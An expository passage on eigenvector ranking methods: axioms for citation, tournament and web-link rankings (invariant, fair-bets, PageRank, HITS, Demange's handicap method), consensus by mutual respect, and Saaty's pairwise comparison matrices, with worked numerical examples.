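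### When the reference-intensity axiom is wanted

Weak homogeneity and weak consistency apply only to journals with equally many references. For such journals the Liebowitz-Palmer method is the same as the invariant method, because dividing every column by the same number doesn't change the eigenvector, so it satisfies both axioms. It also satisfies the splitting axiom if the entries are averages per citing article and we divide the scores by article counts at the end. If the entries were total citations, splitting a journal in two would halve its weight as an expert as well as its citations.

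The two methods differ only in how they treat reference intensity, so the choice between them depends on what a column total means. Invariance to reference intensity suits citations, where a longer bibliography shouldn't bring more influence, but not electoral districts, where the totals are numbers of voters.

The axiom is also wrong for sport. Several researchers have applied PageRank to tennis matches, counting each loss as a vote for the winner, to find the best player in history. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* points out that if the top player had lost a thousand times as many matches, with the same share of losses to each opponent, he would still come first. This follows directly from the axiom.

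### Fair bets and the invariant method

Slutzki and Volij describe exactly where the invariant and fair-bets methods part. Both satisfy uniformity, which says that if everyone has the same number of wins and the same number of losses, everyone gets the same score. Fair-bets is the only method that also satisfies the following two axioms:

- Neutrality. If all players are level in wins, losses and scores, and some pairs then play extra games that they split evenly, the scores stay equal.
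- Inverse proportionality to losses. Multiplying a player's losses by a number divides his score, relative to everyone else's, by that number.

The invariant method is the only one that combines uniformity with invariance to reference intensity and weak additivity. Weak additivity applies when each item has as many citations as references and scores are proportional to citations. If the two items in some pairs then add equally many references to each other, all scores must stay proportional to citations. This result assumes that items don't value themselves.

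Suppose that X, Y and Z each play three games against each of the others. X beats both Y and Z 2–1, and Y beats Z 2–1. The table also shows the scores after we double X's losses.

| Player | Wins | Losses | Invariant | Fair-bets | Invariant, X's losses doubled | Fair-bets, X's losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 0.370 | 0.5 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
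| Z | 2 | 4 | 0.296 | 0.2 | 0.296 | 0.267 |

The invariant method doesn't react to X's extra defeats, while fair-bets puts Y first.

The same numbers illustrate Slutzki and Volij's proof. Multiplying X's losses by 5, Y's by 3 and Z's by 2 gives X 10 wins and 10 losses, Y 9 of each and Z 8 of each. Uniformity and neutrality together require equal scores whenever each player's wins equal their losses, because adding evenly split games can bring everyone to the same totals. By inverse proportionality, undoing the multiplication changes the scores to 5 : 3 : 2. The totals 10, 9 and 8 are the invariant scores up to scale.

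The two methods differ most clearly in a two-player match. If one player wins nine games out of ten, fair-bets gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, while the invariant method gives 0.5 each, since each player gets the other's whole vote. Slutzki and Volij define reciprocity as the property that two players' scores are in proportion to their wins. They prove that fair-bets is the only method that satisfies reciprocity and a consistency axiom without the restriction to equal totals. The invariant method violates reciprocity in this match, although they remark that it satisfies it.

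One problem with fair-bets is that it rewards wins over strong opponents more than it punishes losses to weak ones, as Csató (2015) explains in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*. The dual fair-bets method does the opposite. It gives each player a penalty such that his penalty times his number of wins equals the total penalty of the opponents who beat him, counted once per loss. In the earlier tournament with four players, fair-bets ranks them a, b, c, d. The dual penalties are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, so the dual order is b, a, d, c. Players a and b both won two of their three games, but a lost to c, who lost to everyone else, while b lost to a.

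Csató also finds that fair-bets behaves strangely when we add the results of two tournaments, even if everyone plays everyone equally often in both. Suppose K, L and M play four games in each pairing, in two separate events:

| Event | K v L | K v M | L v M | Fair-bets scores (K, L, M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4–0 | 1–3 | 4–0 | 0.455, 0.273, 0.273 |
| Second | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0–4 | 0.143, 0.086, 0.771 |
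| Both together | 5–3 | 2–6 | 4–4 | 0.260, 0.288, 0.452 |

A ranking method can place K above L in each event but below L in the combined results. Of the methods Csató examines, only the one that scores items by wins minus losses always avoids such reversals, and it doesn't account for the strength of the opponents.

### Axioms for links between pages

Palacios-Huerta and Volij's axioms refer to numbers and ratios. Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, wanted axioms that mention only links and the order of the pages. They treat each page as a voter who prefers the pages it links to, with equal votes for each. Five axioms determine the order:

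- Isomorphism. The order doesn't depend on the pages' names.
- Self edge. If a page adds a link to itself, it moves strictly above every page it was level with and stays above those it already beat. The order of the other pages doesn't change.
- Vote by committee. A page can replace its links with links to several new pages, each of which links to the original targets, without changing the order of the existing pages.
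- Collapsing. If two pages have the same outgoing links and no page links to both, merging them doesn't change the order of the others.
- Proxy. Suppose k equally ranked pages link only to one page, which links to k others. Removing the page in the middle and linking the two groups one to one doesn't change the order of the rest.

The self-edge axiom is the easiest to dispute. If a page with d outgoing links adds a link to itself, its score relative to the other pages is multiplied by (d + 1)/d. In the three-page example from Google's patent, B has one outgoing link and half the score of A or C. If B also links to itself, all three scores become equal.

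Altman and Tennenholtz call the result PageRank, but their theorem covers only the version without damping. *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (Was and Skibski, 2021) later gave one axiom system for both the damped and undamped methods. All of these methods satisfy three axioms. An item's score depends only on the part of the network it is connected to. Deleting a vote affects only the items that the voter can reach through chains of votes. Merging two items in proportion to their scores adds the scores and leaves the other items' scores unchanged, provided that the two items and every item they can reach give out the same total vote weight.

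Two further choices then determine the method:

| | Multiplying an expert's votes changes nothing | Multiplying an expert's votes is offset by dividing the votes it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Items that vote in a circle score equally | Invariant | Liebowitz-Palmer |
| An isolated item keeps a basic score | Invariant with damping | Katz's index |

The Liebowitz-Palmer method depends on absolute numbers in the sense that if an item gives others twice as many points and receives half as many, its score halves and no other score changes.

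Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) show in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* that no general method satisfies two reasonable axioms together, transitivity and ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, transitivity requires a page to rank above another if its voters are more numerous and rank higher, and ranked independence requires the order of two pages to depend only on how their voters compare in rank. The invariant method violates both because the weight of a vote also depends on how many ways the voter splits it. A link from a top page that links to a thousand others can count for less than the only link from a modest page.

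### Can a higher valuation hurt an item?

Under the invariant method, when an expert shifts part of their vote from other items to one item, that item's score rises and its position can't get worse. Chien, Dwork and colleagues (2004) proved this in *Link Evolution*. They might not have thought it needed proof if not for Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network slows all the traffic. Raising an expert's raw valuation of an item has the same effect as shifting votes, because column normalisation then raises the item's share of that expert's vote and lowers the others'.

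The first claim follows from a short argument about the random reader. If he returns to an item every m steps on average, he spends 1/m of his time there, so its score is 1/m. When an expert shifts part of its vote from x to j, the reader sometimes goes straight to j where he would otherwise have gone to x and reached j later. No other journey to j gets longer, so the average return time to j falls and its score rises.

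In the three-peer example, if A shifts a tenth of its vote from B to C, its column changes from 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 to 0.6, 0.2, 0.2. C's average return time then falls from 5 steps to 3.75, and its score rises from 0.2 to 0.267. B's score falls from 0.3 to 0.252, below C's.

For the claim about positions, let flow(a, b) be the probability that a reader who starts at a reaches b before he returns to a. Chien and colleagues show that

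rₐ/r_b = flow(b, a) / flow(a, b)

Shifting votes to j never lowers the flow from any item k to j and never raises the flow from j to k, so the ratio of j's score to any other score never falls. In the example, flow(B, C) rises from 0.325 to 0.45 and flow(C, B) falls from 0.4875 to 0.425, so the ratio of C's score to B's rises from 0.667 to 1.059.

Chien and colleagues assume that the matrix is primitive before and after the change. Their result also covers irreducible matrices, because replacing P with (I + P)/2 makes the matrix primitive without changing the scores. In a reducible matrix, an expert with a score of zero can shift its votes without any effect. Boldi, Luongo and Vigna (2018) prove similar results for other methods in *Rank Monotonicity in Centrality Measures*. When an item gains a link, the Liebowitz-Palmer method ranks it strictly above every item it previously tied with or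 outranked, provided the matrix is irreducible. Damped scores do this for any matrix.

These results concern a vote in one direction. In a co-authorship network, a new link adds a vote in each direction, so the item also gives away more of its own vote. Its invariant score still does not fall. *Spectral Rank Monotonicity on Undirected Networks* (2022) recalls that in such a network an item's invariant score is d/2m, where d is its number of links and m is the number of links in the network. One more link changes this to (d + 1)/(2m + 2), which is larger whenever d is less than m. However, *Semi-Monotonicity for Spectral Centrality Measures* (2026) gives an example in which gaining a link lowers an item's damped score, whatever the damping factor. With a factor of 1/2, the score falls from 0.300 to 0.292.

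### Objections

Serrano also uses his example of friendly and hostile citations to criticize the axioms, because under weak homogeneity both kinds count the same. The simplest reply is to leave hostile citations out of the matrix. Serrano's two journals cite each other equally often, so each scores 0.5. If half of journal 2's citations of journal 1 are hostile and we drop them, the scores become 0.4 and 0.6. But somebody has to read the citations to identify the hostile ones, and Serrano concludes that every remedy for his objections requires more careful reading.

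He also notes that some contributions are too famous to be cited. Economists who use Nash equilibrium rarely cite Nash's original article, so it gets little credit from them. No method can recover citations that are missing from the matrix. The problem is smaller for journals than for individual authors if we count only citations to recent articles, because few articles become textbook knowledge that quickly. Palacios-Huerta and Volij did this when they used citations made in 2000 to articles from 1993 to 1999.

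Another problem is that column normalisation gives each journal one vote but doesn't weight the articles within it equally. Suppose a journal publishes two articles, one with 10 references, all to X, and one with 90, all to Y. X then gets a tenth of the journal's vote and Y gets nine tenths. The splitting axiom doesn't help, because it applies only to parts with identical citation patterns. We can fix this by dividing each article's reference counts by its total number of references before adding the articles together, which gives X and Y half each. We could go further and rank the articles themselves, but their citation matrix is normally reducible.

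Boldi, Luongo and Vigna object to singling out a method by axioms, arguing that axioms that leave only one method usually have to be tailored to it and mean little for other methods. They prefer to test many methods against a few general properties such as monotonicity. Weak consistency is open to their objection, since its formula for the reduced table is exactly the elimination step for the invariant equations. Axioms can also rule out every method, as happens when Serrano's axiom on boundary journals is added to the list. All the axioms for journals require the peer setting. For experts who are not themselves ranked, Demange starts from a different axiom, homogeneity, which leads to a method based on handicaps.

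## How to weight experts who are not themselves ranked

The invariant method weights each expert by the expert's own score, but representatives who divide a city's budget and reviewers who judge grant proposals have no scores. Even when the experts are the items being ranked, a good item can be a poor judge. In both cases, we can instead derive the weights from how each expert's valuations relate to the final scores, or ask the experts to rate one another as judges.

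### Hubs and authorities

Kleinberg, in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, gives every web page two scores, one as an authority and one as a hub. Authorities are the best pages on a topic. They often don't link to one another because they compete, as car makers and search engines do. Hubs are pages that link to many authorities, such as an obscure page that lists all the car makers. A page's hub score is high if it links to good authorities, and its authority score is high if good hubs link to it. The method is known as HITS, for hyperlink-induced topic search.

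Hubs don't have to be authorities, so the method works for any experts and items. With rᵢ for the score of item i and qⱼ for the weight of expert j, the equations are:

rᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼqⱼ

qⱼ = λ Σᵢ πᵢⱼrᵢ

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r = λππᵀr, where πᵀ is the transpose of π, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The scores are therefore the Perron eigenvector of ππᵀ, and the weights are the Perron eigenvector of πᵀπ. If experts can only name items or leave them out, the entry of ππᵀ for two different items is the number of experts who name both, and each diagonal entry is the number who name that item.

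Suppose six critics recommend restaurants. Critics 1 and 2 name X and Y, critic 3 names X and Z, and critics 4, 5 and 6 name only Z. The matrix ππᵀ is:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The largest eigenvalue is 5.145, and the scores are 0.399 for X, 0.253 for Y and 0.348 for Z. The counting method puts Z first, with 4 of the 9 votes. HITS puts X first because X's supporters also support other restaurants with high scores.

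However, a critic's weight here is the sum of the scores of the restaurants they name, so naming more restaurants raises it. If we normalise the columns first, critics 1, 2 and 3 give half a vote to each restaurant they name, and the HITS scores become 0.092, 0.016 and 0.892. Z now wins by a wide margin. Column normalisation changes the counting scores much less, to 0.250, 0.167 and 0.583.

Kleinberg used unnormalised links to answer search queries. He took about 200 pages from a text search engine, added the pages they linked to and up to 50 pages linking to each, and deleted links within the same site. For the query "java", the pages with the most incoming links included advertisements for Caribbean holidays, because such pages are popular whatever the topic. The top five authorities under HITS were all about the programming language. When he started from Honda's home page instead of a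 query, the top ten were all car makers' pages. After about 20 rounds of alternating between the two equations, the top-ranked pages almost always stopped changing.

### When HITS has one answer

If every valuation is positive, so is every entry of ππᵀ, and the scores are unique. If some valuations are zero, ππᵀ must be irreducible to guarantee unique scores. This means that a chain of items connects any two items, and some expert values both members of each neighbouring pair in the chain.

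HITS always converges, because ππᵀ has no negative eigenvalues that could make the scores alternate. But the limit can depend on the starting scores. *A Survey of Eigenvector Methods for Web Information Retrieval* (Langville and Meyer, 2005) gives an example with four pages. Pages 2 and 3 link to page 1, and page 4 links to pages 2 and 3. No page links both to page 1 and to another page, so the authorities fall into two groups. Equal starting scores lead to final scores of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, while starting scores of 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2 lead to 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

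This happens because both groups have the eigenvalue 2. If a fifth page links to page 1, page 1's eigenvalue rises to 3 and page 1 gets the whole score. The ranking is then unique but hardly better. *Authority rankings from HITS, PageRank, and SALSA* (Farahat, LoFaro and colleagues, 2006) modifies the matrix of links so that HITS gives a unique ranking whenever the links, ignoring their direction, connect all the pages. Langville and Meyer note that a change similar to damping also works.

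### Equalising items and experts with handicaps

In sport, a handicap evens out a contest between players of different strength. Demange treats an item's handicap as the inverse of its score, hᵢ = 1/rᵢ, so an item that is twice as good has half the handicap. With n items and m experts, the handicap-based method looks for handicaps and expert weights that satisfy:

Σⱼ πᵢⱼqⱼhᵢ = 1 for every item i

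Σᵢ πᵢⱼhᵢqⱼ = n/m for every expert j

The first condition makes all the items equally strong once we apply the handicaps. The second makes every expert hand out the same number of handicap points. Replacing hᵢ with 1/rᵢ gives:

rᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼqⱼ

qⱼ = (n/m) / Σᵢ (πᵢⱼ/rᵢ)

*Collective attention and ranking methods* (Demange, 2010) motivates the rule for the weights with an adjustment process. We start with equal weights and calculate the handicaps. If an expert gives large shares to items with high handicaps, that expert has too much influence, so we reduce their weight, recalculate the handicaps, and repeat.

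The matrix with rows (4, 2) and (1, 2) has normalised columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Equal weights give scores of 0.65 and 0.35, so the handicaps are 1/0.65 = 1.54 and 1/0.35 = 2.86. Expert 1 hands out 0.8 × 1.54 + 0.2 × 2.86 = 1.80 points, fewer than expert 2's 2.20, and so gets the larger weight. The table shows the first rounds, with weights scaled to sum to 1.

| Round | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 | Score of item 1 | Score of item 2 |
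|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.6500 | 0.3500 |
| 1 | 0.5495 | 0.4505 | 0.6648 | 0.3352 |
| 2 | 0.5549 | 0.4451 | 0.6665 | 0.3335 |
| 3 | 0.5555 | 0.4445 | 0.6666 | 0.3334 |
| Limit | 5/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each round rescales the rows of the table and then its columns, so that the row sums approach 1 and the column sums approach n/m. Statisticians and economists have long used this procedure, known as iterative proportional fitting or the RAS method, to adjust tables to known totals. Here we want the multipliers rather than the adjusted table. The procedure converges for all positive matrices.

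For a positive matrix, the handicap-based scores exist and are unique. Demange proves existence with a convex minimisation problem. To prove uniqueness, let p be the balanced table with entries hᵢπᵢⱼqⱼ, and suppose that other handicaps and weights give another balanced table. We get the second table by multiplying each row i of p by some aᵢ and each column j by some bⱼ. Let a be the largest of the aᵢ.

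1. Column j of the new table adds up to bⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼaᵢ, which is at most abⱼn/m. It must equal n/m, so abⱼ is at least 1.
2. The row with the largest multiplier adds up to an average of the numbers abⱼ, weighted by that row's entries in p. This average must be 1, so every abⱼ is exactly 1.
3. Step 1 then holds with equality, which is possible only if every aᵢ equals a.

The second solution is therefore the first on another scale, and the scores have the same proportions.

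### Homogeneity

In the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the two items tie, since each gets a 2 from one expert and a 1 from the other. If both experts double their valuation of item 1, the rows become (4, 2) and (1, 2). Demange's homogeneity axiom requires that if every expert multiplies the valuation of an item by the same factor, its score relative to the others changes by that factor. Item 1's score must therefore be twice item 2's, which gives 2/3 and 1/3.

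| Method | Scores | Ratio | Unaffected if an expert scales a column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.667, 0.333 | 2 | No |
| Counting, columns normalised | 13/20, 7/20 | 1.86 | Yes |
| HITS, columns normalised | 0.663, 0.337 | 1.97 | Yes |
| Invariant | 5/7, 2/7 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Handicap-based | 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | Yes |

Normalised counting gives too low a ratio because expert 1 already preferred item 1. Doubling that item's valuations raises expert 1's total from 3 to 5 but expert 2's only from 3 to 4, so normalising shrinks expert 1's valuations more. The invariant method, which applies only if the two experts are also the two items, gives too high a ratio because item 1's higher score also gives more weight to expert 1, its main supporter. Plain counting gives the right ratio, but its scores change when an expert doubles every valuation, as C did earlier.

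Demange proves that only the handicap-based method satisfies homogeneity, intensity invariance and uniformity. Intensity invariance means that scores do not depend on reference intensity. Uniformity means that items score equally if every column sums to 1 and all the row sums are equal. The example illustrates the proof's three steps. The balanced table has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), so uniformity gives the items equal scores. Doubling the first row makes the scores 2/3 and 1/3 by homogeneity. Multiplying both columns by 3 gives the original matrix and, by intensity invariance, does not change the scores. We can reach any positive matrix in this way, by multiplying the rows of its balanced table by the handicap-based scores and then rescaling the columns.

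If we drop intensity invariance and instead require rows with equal sums to get equal scores in every positive matrix, counting is the only method that also satisfies homogeneity. The handicap-based method is therefore the counterpart of counting when an expert's total shouldn't matter.

Because the invariant method violates homogeneity, it can reverse the order of two items. In Demange's example, three peers start with equal scores. Everyone's valuation of item 1 then rises by a factor of 10/9, everyone's valuation of item 3 falls to a third, and item 2's valuations don't change. The invariant scores become 0.381, 0.394 and 0.225, so item 2 overtakes item 1, although everyone now prefers item 1 to item 2 by more than before. This happens because item 1 depended on peer 3's vote, which lost weight as item 3's score fell. The handicap-based scores are 0.455, 0.409 and 0.136, so item 1 ranks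 first. Whether the reversal is a fault depends on the setting, since we should trust peer 3 less if we believe that weak items are poor judges.

Homogeneity makes sense only when the ratios between valuations are meaningful, so it can't apply to ranks from 1 to n or to links that are either present or absent.

### When zeros rule out a handicap-based ranking

Multiplying a zero by a weight and a handicap leaves it at zero, so the balanced table must have zeros in the same places as the original. Sometimes no such table exists. With the six critics and three restaurants, each critic must give 1/2 point in total and each restaurant must receive 1. Critics 4, 5 and 6 name only Z, so they would give it 1.5 points, which is too many.

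Demange shows that a unique handicap-based ranking exists exactly when two conditions hold. First, chains of shared experts must connect all the items. Second, every group of experts smaller than the whole panel must name a larger share of the items than its share of the panel. For example, if there are as many experts as items, each expert must name at least two items. HITS needs only the first condition, so it works for the critics.

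The invariant method's condition for a unique answer differs from those of HITS and the handicap-based method. If page 1 links to page 2, page 2 to page 3 and page 3 to page 1, the invariant scores are 1/3 each, but the other two methods have no unique answer because no page links to two others.

### What the weights reward

If the columns are normalised, an expert's HITS weight is proportional to the average score of the items the expert votes for. The handicap-based method uses the harmonic mean instead, which penalises votes for weak items much more. If an expert splits a vote evenly between items scoring 0.9 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.455 and the harmonic mean is 0.020.

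Neither rule measures whether an expert is right, or even how close the expert comes to the final result. In one of Demange's examples, three representatives propose shares of a budget for education, and the rest goes to health:

| Representative | Share for education | HITS weight | Handicap-based weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.362 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.302 | 0.296 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.336 | 0.333 |

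Education's final share is 0.665 under HITS and 0.667 under the handicap-based method. Representative 3 proposed almost exactly that, but representative 1, who asked for far more, gets the largest weight. Both methods favour experts who back the leading items most strongly. An expert who is right when most of the panel is wrong loses influence.

A simple average gives education 0.656, so the choice of method hardly matters here. When experts largely agree, HITS and the handicap-based method give them nearly equal weights, so the scores are close to the average of the normalised columns.

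In the peer setting, the weights can differ sharply from the scores. Demange's 2010 paper considers three peers. Peer 1 splits its vote between peers 2 and 3, who vote for each other. With tiny positive numbers in place of the zero votes, the HITS scores approach 0, 1/2 and 1/2, but the expert weights approach 1/3 each. Peer 1's vote therefore counts about as much as each of the others, whereas the invariant method would give it almost no weight.

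### Ten items that cite one another

Demange takes a larger example from *A Deeper Investigation of PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* by Boldi, Santini and Vigna. Ten items cite one another, and five of them cite item 0. Four of these, items 6 to 9, cite nothing else. Items 4 and 5 cite only each other. Small positive numbers replace the zeros.

| Item | Invariant | HITS | Handicap-based | HITS weight | Handicap-based weight |
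|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0049 | 0.9152 | 0.9595 | 0.0034 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.4943 | 0.0037 | 0.0248 | 0.0008 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 0.4939 | 0.0032 | 0.0066 | 0.0009 | 0.0230 |
| 6 to 9, each | 0.0011 | 0.0031 | 0.0002 | 0.2141 | 0.2385 |

Item 0 has the most citations but scores only 0.005 under the invariant method. Its supporters are weak items, so their votes carry little weight. Item 0 also sends a fifth of its vote to item 1, which passes some of it on to item 4. Items 4 and 5 form a closed group, so votes that reach them hardly ever return. HITS and the handicap-based method let items 6 to 9 be good experts without being good items, and give item 0 a score above 0.9.

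Demange attributes item 0's low score to the invariant method's use of scores as expert weights, but the very small values that replace the zeros also contribute. The published invariant scores correspond to a damping factor of 0.999. With the usual 0.85, item 0, the most cited item, would score 0.219 and nearly tie for first place with item 4, at 0.223. Item 5 would score 0.206.

The handicap-based result also depends on the small numbers. Items 6 to 9 are 40% of the experts but cite only 10% of the items, so no handicap-based ranking exists without them.

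### Thirty-seven economics journals

On real citation data, the methods differ much less. Demange ranked 37 economics journals using Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data. The table shows scores and weights per article, scaled so that the average article scores 2.7.

| Journal | Invariant | HITS | Handicap-based | Handicap-based weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Econometrica* | 11.74 | 9.77 | 9.65 | 3.42 |
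| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 11.44 | 9.74 | 10.02 | 5.34 |
| *Journal of Economic Literature* | 9.26 | 9.49 | 9.65 | 8.16 |
| *Journal of Political Economy* | 7.56 | 7.00 | 7.22 | 4.15 |
| *American Economic Review* | 7.52 | 6.91 | 7.01 | 2.48 |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 7.42 | 5.86 | 5.99 | 5.59 |
| *Economic Theory* | 2.12 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 2.14 |
| *Journal of Financial Economics* | 1.74 | 2.41 | 2.96 | 3.71 |
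| *Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics* | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 2.84 |

The same six journals lead under all three methods. *Econometrica* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* swap places under the handicap-based method, but their scores are close under all three. Among the lower-ranked journals, *Economic Theory* loses a third of its invariant score, and the *Oxford Bulletin*'s score more than doubles. *Econometrica*'s score is 37 times the *Oxford Bulletin*'s under the invariant method and 14 times under the handicap-based method.

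Five of the top six journals lose some of their score because they get an unusually large share of their citations from one another. The invariant method weights those citations by the citing journals' high scores, while the other methods give these journals much lower weights.

Demange thinks the weights are more informative than the differences between the rankings. She takes the high weight of the *Journal of Economic Literature* as a sign that the weights are meaningful. Because the *American Economic Review*'s weight is slightly below average, she infers that it cites the top journals no more than other journals do. But these weights are per article, and the handicap-based method starts from one vote per journal, so a journal with few articles gets a high weight whatever it cites. To compare how journals cite, we should first multiply each weight by the journal's number of articles.

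### Weights from mutual respect

Experts can also rate one another. Morris DeGroot proposed a model of this kind in 1974, and Lehrer and Wagner turned it into a theory of rational consensus in 1981. Each expert divides one vote among all the experts, including themselves, according to how much they respect each one's judgement. Each expert then replaces their valuation with the average of everyone's valuations, weighted by the share of the vote they gave each expert, and they all repeat this until they agree.

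Suppose experts A, B and C must decide what share of a budget a project should get, and they rate one another as the three peers did in the earlier example. A gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to A, B and C respectively, B gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C gives 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45.

| Round | A's proposal | B's proposal | C's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.640 |
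| 2 | 0.526 | 0.540 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.535 | 0.540 | 0.552 |
| Limit | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 |

For example, A's first revision is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.5. The revisions converge to the average of the original proposals, weighted by the experts' invariant scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which we compute from the table of ratings. The ratings must therefore meet the conditions for a unique answer. If the panel splits into two camps that respect only their own members, each camp reaches its own consensus.

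This procedure still assumes that being good means judging well, but it now makes that assumption about the experts instead of the items. It gives A's opinion of B and C the same weight as A's opinion of the project, though someone can know a lot about schools without knowing who else does.

Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, examine whether the procedure is rational. Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic because it amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. Martini and colleagues reply that this applies only to people who already accept the model. They see a better argument in the tension between trusting someone's judgement and disagreeing with it. Averaging relieves that tension, but so would lowering one's opinion of the other person, and the argument gives no reason to prefer this kind of average to others.

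They also question the repetition. After a few rounds everyone has taken the others' opinions into account, and further rounds may only add bias and reward stubbornness. In the example, if C keeps 90% of its vote instead of 45% and divides the rest between A and B in the same proportions as before, C's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.579 and the consensus from 0.540 to 0.663. Deleting the self-ratings prevents this, giving weights of 0.385, 0.404 and 0.212 and a consensus of 0.565 in both cases.

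A weighted geometric mean is just as defensible as the arithmetic one. In the example, taking the geometric mean of the original proposals with the same weights gives 0.549 instead of 0.540, after rescaling so that the two shares sum to 1. Gilardoni and Clayton showed that repeated geometric averaging reaches a consensus under essentially the same conditions as arithmetic averaging, so convergence is no reason to prefer either mean.

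Martini and colleagues think the underlying problem is that the model doesn't define what the ratings measure or where they come from. When there is a fact to estimate, we could instead choose the weights that minimise the expected error, given each expert's bias and precision. They find the model more convincing for disagreements about values and preferences, where there is no such error to minimise. Dividing a budget is often such a disagreement, and Wagner's *Consensus through respect* (1978) uses the allocation of funds as an example.

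## How to rank from judgements of pairs

People often find it easier to compare two items than to give each of twenty items a score. Saaty's eigenvector method builds a ranking from such comparisons. For each pair, an expert judges how many times better one item is than the other. The Perron eigenvector of the resulting table gives the items' scores, called weights in the literature on this method. The method is the core of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular procedure for decisions with several criteria. Saaty (2013) illustrates it with a family choosing a house. The family compares the criteria in pairs to find their weights, and then compares the houses in pairs on each criterion. A house's final score is the sum of its weights on the criteria, each multiplied by the weight of that criterion.

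### The pairwise comparison matrix

The expert judges each pair on a scale from 1 to 9. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) lists the meanings of the numbers, such as 1 for equally preferable, 3 for weakly more preferable, 5 for strongly and 9 for absolutely. The entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j is the judgement of item i against item j. The opposite entry aⱼᵢ is its reciprocal, and the diagonal entries are 1, so n items require n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 6 for four items and 45 for ten.

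The matrix is square, as in the peer setting, but one expert supplies all the entries. Column j contains that expert's valuations of all the items in units of item j.

### Consistent judgements return the true weights

Suppose three stones weigh 6, 3 and 1 kilograms, and the expert judges every ratio correctly. The matrix has rows (1, 2, 6), (1/2, 1, 3) and (1/6, 1/3, 1). Multiplying the first row by the weights gives 1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 18, which is three times the first stone's weight. The other rows give 9 and 3, which are also three times the weights of their stones.

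For any number n of items, if aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ, then every product aᵢⱼwⱼ equals wᵢ, so the n products in row i add up to nwᵢ. The true weights are therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue n. Since they are all positive, they are the Perron eigenvector, which by Perron's theorem is the only positive eigenvector up to scaling.

A pairwise comparison matrix is consistent if aᵢⱼaⱼₖ = aᵢₖ for all i, j and k, so that every indirect comparison agrees with the direct one. The entries of a consistent matrix are always ratios of weights. We can take the first column as the weights, because consistency gives aᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁a₁ⱼ = aᵢ₁/aⱼ₁.

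Real judgements are rarely consistent. The scale allows 24,137,569 matrices for four items, and Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of them are consistent.

### Otherwise the eigenvalue exceeds n

Let w be the Perron eigenvector of any pairwise comparison matrix, and define εᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼwⱼ/wᵢ. This is the judgement divided by the ratio of the weights, so it is 1 when the weights reproduce the judgement. Dividing row i of the eigenvector equation by wᵢ gives

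λ = Σⱼ εᵢⱼ

Add this up over all n rows. The diagonal terms are 1, and εⱼᵢ = 1/εᵢⱼ, so

nλ = n + Σᵢ<ⱼ (εᵢⱼ + 1/εᵢⱼ)

A positive number t plus its inverse is at least 2, with equality only when t = 1, because t + 1/t − 2 = (t − 1)²/t. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nλ is at least n + n(n − 1) = n². The eigenvalue λ is therefore at least n, and it equals n only if the weights reproduce every judgement, meaning the matrix is consistent.

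### A worked example

*Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) discusses the following matrix for four items. The last two columns give the weights in percent, by the eigenvector method and by an alternative described below.

| Item | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Eigenvector | Row geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
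| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 26.3 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The eigenvalue is about 4.196. By the proof above, the excess of 0.196 over 4 is the sum of the terms ε + 1/ε − 2, divided by n.

| Pair | Judgement | Ratio of weights | ε | ε + 1/ε − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.02 | 0.000 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3.63 | 1.10 | 0.009 |
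| 1 and 4 | 7 | 6.52 | 1.07 | 0.005 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 0.236 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.60 | 0.266 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 0.269 |

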